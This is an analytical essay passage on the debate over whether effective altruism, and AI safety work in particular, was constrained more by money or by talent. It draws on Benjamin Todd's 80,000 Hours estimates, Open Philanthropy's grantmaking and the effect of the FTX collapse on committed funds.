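Todd, by then chief executive, went further in a podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). He divided the movement's history into three stages. In about 2012 it needed money. Salaries at 80,000 Hours were around £15,000 a year, so another $100,000 would have paid for four people. Then Open Philanthropy and other rich donors arrived, and for a while the movement needed able people of almost any kind, including junior ones. By 2020 it mostly needed specialists, and organisations with the capacity to find, assess, train and manage newcomers. Todd thought a new graduate without particular skills might find it a little harder to get a job than in 2016.

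Todd conceded a good deal to the applicants by describing a bottleneck at entry and dating it to the previous couple of years, when they had been applying.

Todd gave AI safety as his example of a field still short of people. DeepMind, OpenAI and even some nonprofits had money to hire safety researchers, and there were academic posts too, so anyone above a certain standard could usually find a job. Arden Koehler, a researcher at 80,000 Hours, asked why DeepMind couldn't simply pay to train or recruit more researchers. Todd answered, much as he had in 2015, that people who really care about the problem choose better research topics, and that money can't quickly make anyone care. Fellowships and public education might help, but they take years. So the shortage was temporary, but it mattered because he thought the work was urgent.

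The claim about a standard is plausible, but Todd didn't say where the standard lies or how many people just missed it, so he left the main question open. If employers had set it high because they had nobody to supervise weaker researchers, they would have lowered it once they had more supervisors.

Todd's reading of Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round has the same problem. Muehlhauser had concluded that the applicant pool was strong but that the ability to use it was weak. Todd replied that a foundation with billions of dollars would surely have hired a sixth person if it had found one who could "hit the ground running". That is probably true, but someone who can do an unfamiliar job immediately needs no training. Todd acknowledged that a lack of managers might also have been part of the problem.

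Todd also offered an argument that did not depend on how much money the movement had. Someone strongly motivated to work on AI risk can get a salary from a university, a government or another foundation and steer that job towards the problem, which a $100,000 donation can't do by itself. Koehler objected that 80,000 Hours chose problems partly because existing institutions neglected them, so such jobs must be hard to find. Todd answered that nothing would happen in these places unless someone who cared went there. The argument works better for a tenured professor, who can choose her own subject, than for a new graduate who first has to persuade a supervisor.

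Todd guessed in 2020 that the number of people was growing by about 30 per cent a year, or nearly threefold over four years. No new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared. He concluded that the funding overhang (money committed to a cause beyond what its people and projects could use) had shrunk. Some remained, since Open Philanthropy would have seriously considered a good plan to spend $10 million or even $100 million. It also knew of smaller projects it would have liked to fund but had no time to assess. Koehler pointed out that a shortage of grantmakers can look just like a shortage of money.

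### The tenfold rise in donations

Part of Todd's 2015 forecast was that donations from people earning to give would rise tenfold within a couple of years. That would require donations to more than triple each year.

The donors themselves expected nothing like that. In the summer of 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people who were earning to give, and had supported it or CEA, how much they expected to donate. Together they were giving $5.6 million a year and expected that to reach $16.3 million in five years. A year later, after one large donor had sharply raised their planned giving and two others had left for direct work, the figures were $11.1 million and $38.7 million. The later figures amount to growth of 28 per cent a year, or three and a half times in five years.

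These 22 people were only part of the earning-to-give community, and they could not speak for donors who had yet to join. Several were also counting on start-ups they had founded. But they included most of the large donors to organisations that built up the movement, and they had allowed for a one-in-four chance of dropping out. Todd's tenfold rise would have had to come mostly from other donors.

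In the same report, 80,000 Hours warned that the organisations these donors supported could run short of money within five years unless they found new donors, and that there might be no large pool of money ready for new projects. Many of these organisations had been growing their budgets by over 50 per cent a year. At that rate a budget multiplies by about 7.6 in five years, more than twice as fast as the donations. Open Philanthropy generally would not pay more than half of an organisation's costs, so the rest had to come from elsewhere. The warning was about the movement's own institutions, and AI safety groups would have received only part of these donations.

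Todd's forecast about Open Philanthropy turned out much better. He had expected its grants to rise from several tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. According to his later figures for 80,000 Hours, they rose from about $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017, though some multi-year grants inflate the 2017 total. Open Philanthropy then deliberately kept its spending steady for several years to judge its progress and build up its staff. Money was available, but spending was limited partly by the funder's own capacity, as Karnofsky had said in 2015.

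### The count of money and people in 2021

In July 2021, Todd tried to measure both sides in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). He called the figures extremely rough and said he had mostly estimated them off the top of his head. They cover all the movement's causes:

| | 2015 | 2020–21 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed by donors | About $10 billion | About $46 billion | 4.6 times |
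| Money spent in a year | About $160 million | About $420 million | 2.6 times |
| Active members | About 2,500 | About 7,400 | 3 times |

The 2015 membership figure comes from an illustration that Todd described as semi-made-up. The later figure is based on the movement's annual survey and counts everyone who rated their involvement at least 3 out of 5. Only about 2,600 of them counted as committed. Todd missed that distinction at first and corrected the mistake after publication.

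Committed money had grown faster than the number of people, as Todd had predicted. Almost all the growth came from two sources. Moskovitz's fortune had grown 2.6-fold since 2015, and in that time Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Todd's figures imply that the FTX money came to about $18 billion, nearly two fifths of the total. He called the exchange's success arguably a huge vindication of earning to give. The tenfold rise had in a sense happened, but several years late and through one company. The money was also only pledged, and FTX's founders were still giving away only millions a year.

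Unlike the money promised, the money spent grew only about as fast as the number of people. Todd's estimates work out at roughly $64,000 per active member in 2015, and about $65,000 in early 2020 if you use the 6,500 members counted in the 2019 survey.

Todd thought committed money was the better measure, since it determines how much the movement can do in the long run, and donors may have good reasons to wait. It is a fair measure of how big the movement will become. But a safety researcher's chances of getting a grant in 2019 depended on how much money funders were giving out and how many others were applying. On that measure, there is little sign that money was becoming easier to get.

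The totals also covered causes other than AI safety. In the discussion of *Is effective altruism growing?*, Todd noted that Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy expected its money to be split about equally between the long-run future and global health. Todd had the impression that funds for the long-run future had grown faster than those for global health. He also thought that donors for the long-run future had been spending about 3 per cent of their capital a year in early 2020, against about 1 per cent for the movement as a whole, so less of their money was left unspent. According to a footnote, it took longer to spend money on AI safety than on biosecurity because AI safety had no existing professional community for donors to fund.

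By 2021 Todd thought the scarcest people were those who could put money to use: researchers with ideas for very large projects, managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could assess them. He would typically have preferred one more such person to a donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. For more junior and supporting roles, the equivalent donation ranged from $400,000 to $4 million a year. But he also estimated, from a quick count of job advertisements, that about 240 supporting roles a year came up in the fields 80,000 Hours recommended most, and that about 1,000 members early in their careers wanted to start in such jobs. That is about four people for each job, which isn't extreme competition but doesn't look like a shortage of willing recruits either.

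Readers asked again why a movement with so much money did not pay more. Todd guessed that doubling salaries at organisations that already paid reasonably well would enlarge the pool of recruits by about 10 per cent. If ten staff each cost $100,000 and produce $1 million of value, doubling pay to gain an eleventh raises total value from $10 million to $11 million and total costs from $1 million to $2.2 million, so the net gain falls from $9 million to $8.8 million. A raise of about 80 per cent would break even if it attracted the same extra recruit.

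Todd's own figures for leaders lead to the opposite conclusion. If each of the ten produces $3 million of value, doubling their pay increases the net gain from $29 million to $30.8 million. Todd also worried about how high salaries would look to the public, though he was open to raising them further. But for the scarcest people, his estimates implied either that organisations should have offered much more or that the estimated values were too high, the same two possibilities left by the argument about the 2018 survey.

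### The end of "funding overhang"

The new phrase soon caused the same trouble as the old one. In an October 2021 talk, published as 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd said that the extra money did not make fundraising easy and that talking about an overhang had probably been a mistake. Any project that met the funders' bar could get plenty of money, but the bar was still high. By the following summer he had written the post "Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'". The newsletter *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022) listed it beside a reply by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who said in its title that an overhang does not mean money isn't helpful.

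People expected a job when they heard "talent gap" and a grant when they heard "funding overhang". But employers and funders were short of candidates and projects that met their standards, and somebody still had to check whether each one did.

### FTX and afterwards

In *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's fortune at an estimated $24 billion but warned that such assets are hard to value. That August, Todd tweeted a short update to his own article. In November FTX collapsed and Bankman-Fried's fortune disappeared. Moskovitz's wealth had also fallen that year, along with technology shares. A rough estimate that month put the movement's total loss at about 55 per cent of the money committed in mid-2021.

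Todd had illustrated the overhang in 2021 with round numbers. He assumed that donors could spend 2 per cent of their capital each year for ever, and that they would employ 30 per cent of the movement's members at $100,000 each. The last column below extends his method to the position after the losses, with the number of people unchanged:

| | 2015 | 2021 | After the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion | $21 billion |
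| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly income at 2 per cent | $200 million | $1,000 million | $420 million |
| Cost of employing 30 per cent of members | $75 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| Income left over | $125 million | $775 million | $195 million |
| Income per dollar of pay | $2.70 | $4.40 | $1.90 |

The surplus was still larger in dollars than when Todd made his forecast in 2015, but it was smaller relative to the number of people available, because the membership had tripled while the money had only doubled.

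Todd had expected the overhang to last at least another five years, but it shrank drastically within sixteen months, though he had also warned in the same article that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value and that a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies was fairly likely in the short term. In 2015 he had expected money to stay plentiful because the movement attracted rich people and because funding gaps are easy to fill. The first reason proved right, but it also meant that the balance between money and talent could depend on a few volatile fortunes. The second depended on another donor being available.

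The loss also affected grantmaking. The FTX Foundation had quickly become a major funder of organisations working on the long-run future, according to *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, a statement of Open Philanthropy's position. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX and still expected to spend billions of dollars on such causes over the coming decades, but it would raise the bar for its grants and did not know how many existing projects this would affect. Karnofsky, quoted in *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, confirmed that Open Philanthropy's available capital had fallen over the past year, though by less than public estimates suggested.

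Even so, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy were still giving around $700 million a year, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). That figure may count some grants twice, because Good Ventures was Open Philanthropy's main partner. Open Philanthropy had reportedly distributed $500 million by August 2022, which is in line with the "well over $400m" a year that Todd had said in 2015 it would need to spend. The largest share went to global health.

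In May 2023, 80,000 Hours published changes to its advice in response to the collapse. Some later forum posts link to Todd's 2021 article. One, from June 2023, is about how everyone could help solve funding constraints. In another, from December 2024, larger EA organisations would find it nearly impossible to diversify their funding soon, according to its title. Two titles aren't enough to establish how common funding problems were, but they are consistent with the 2024 survey, in which the median organisation could have used another $5 million reasonably well.

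These movement-wide figures don't show whether AI safety was short of talent or money, because a company laboratory could be short of talent while a small nonprofit was short of money. Suppose two capable researchers narrowly missed out on a grant in early 2023 that they would have won a year earlier, when the bar was lower. They would have been short of money in Todd's sense, even if DeepMind still could not find the senior safety researchers it wanted.
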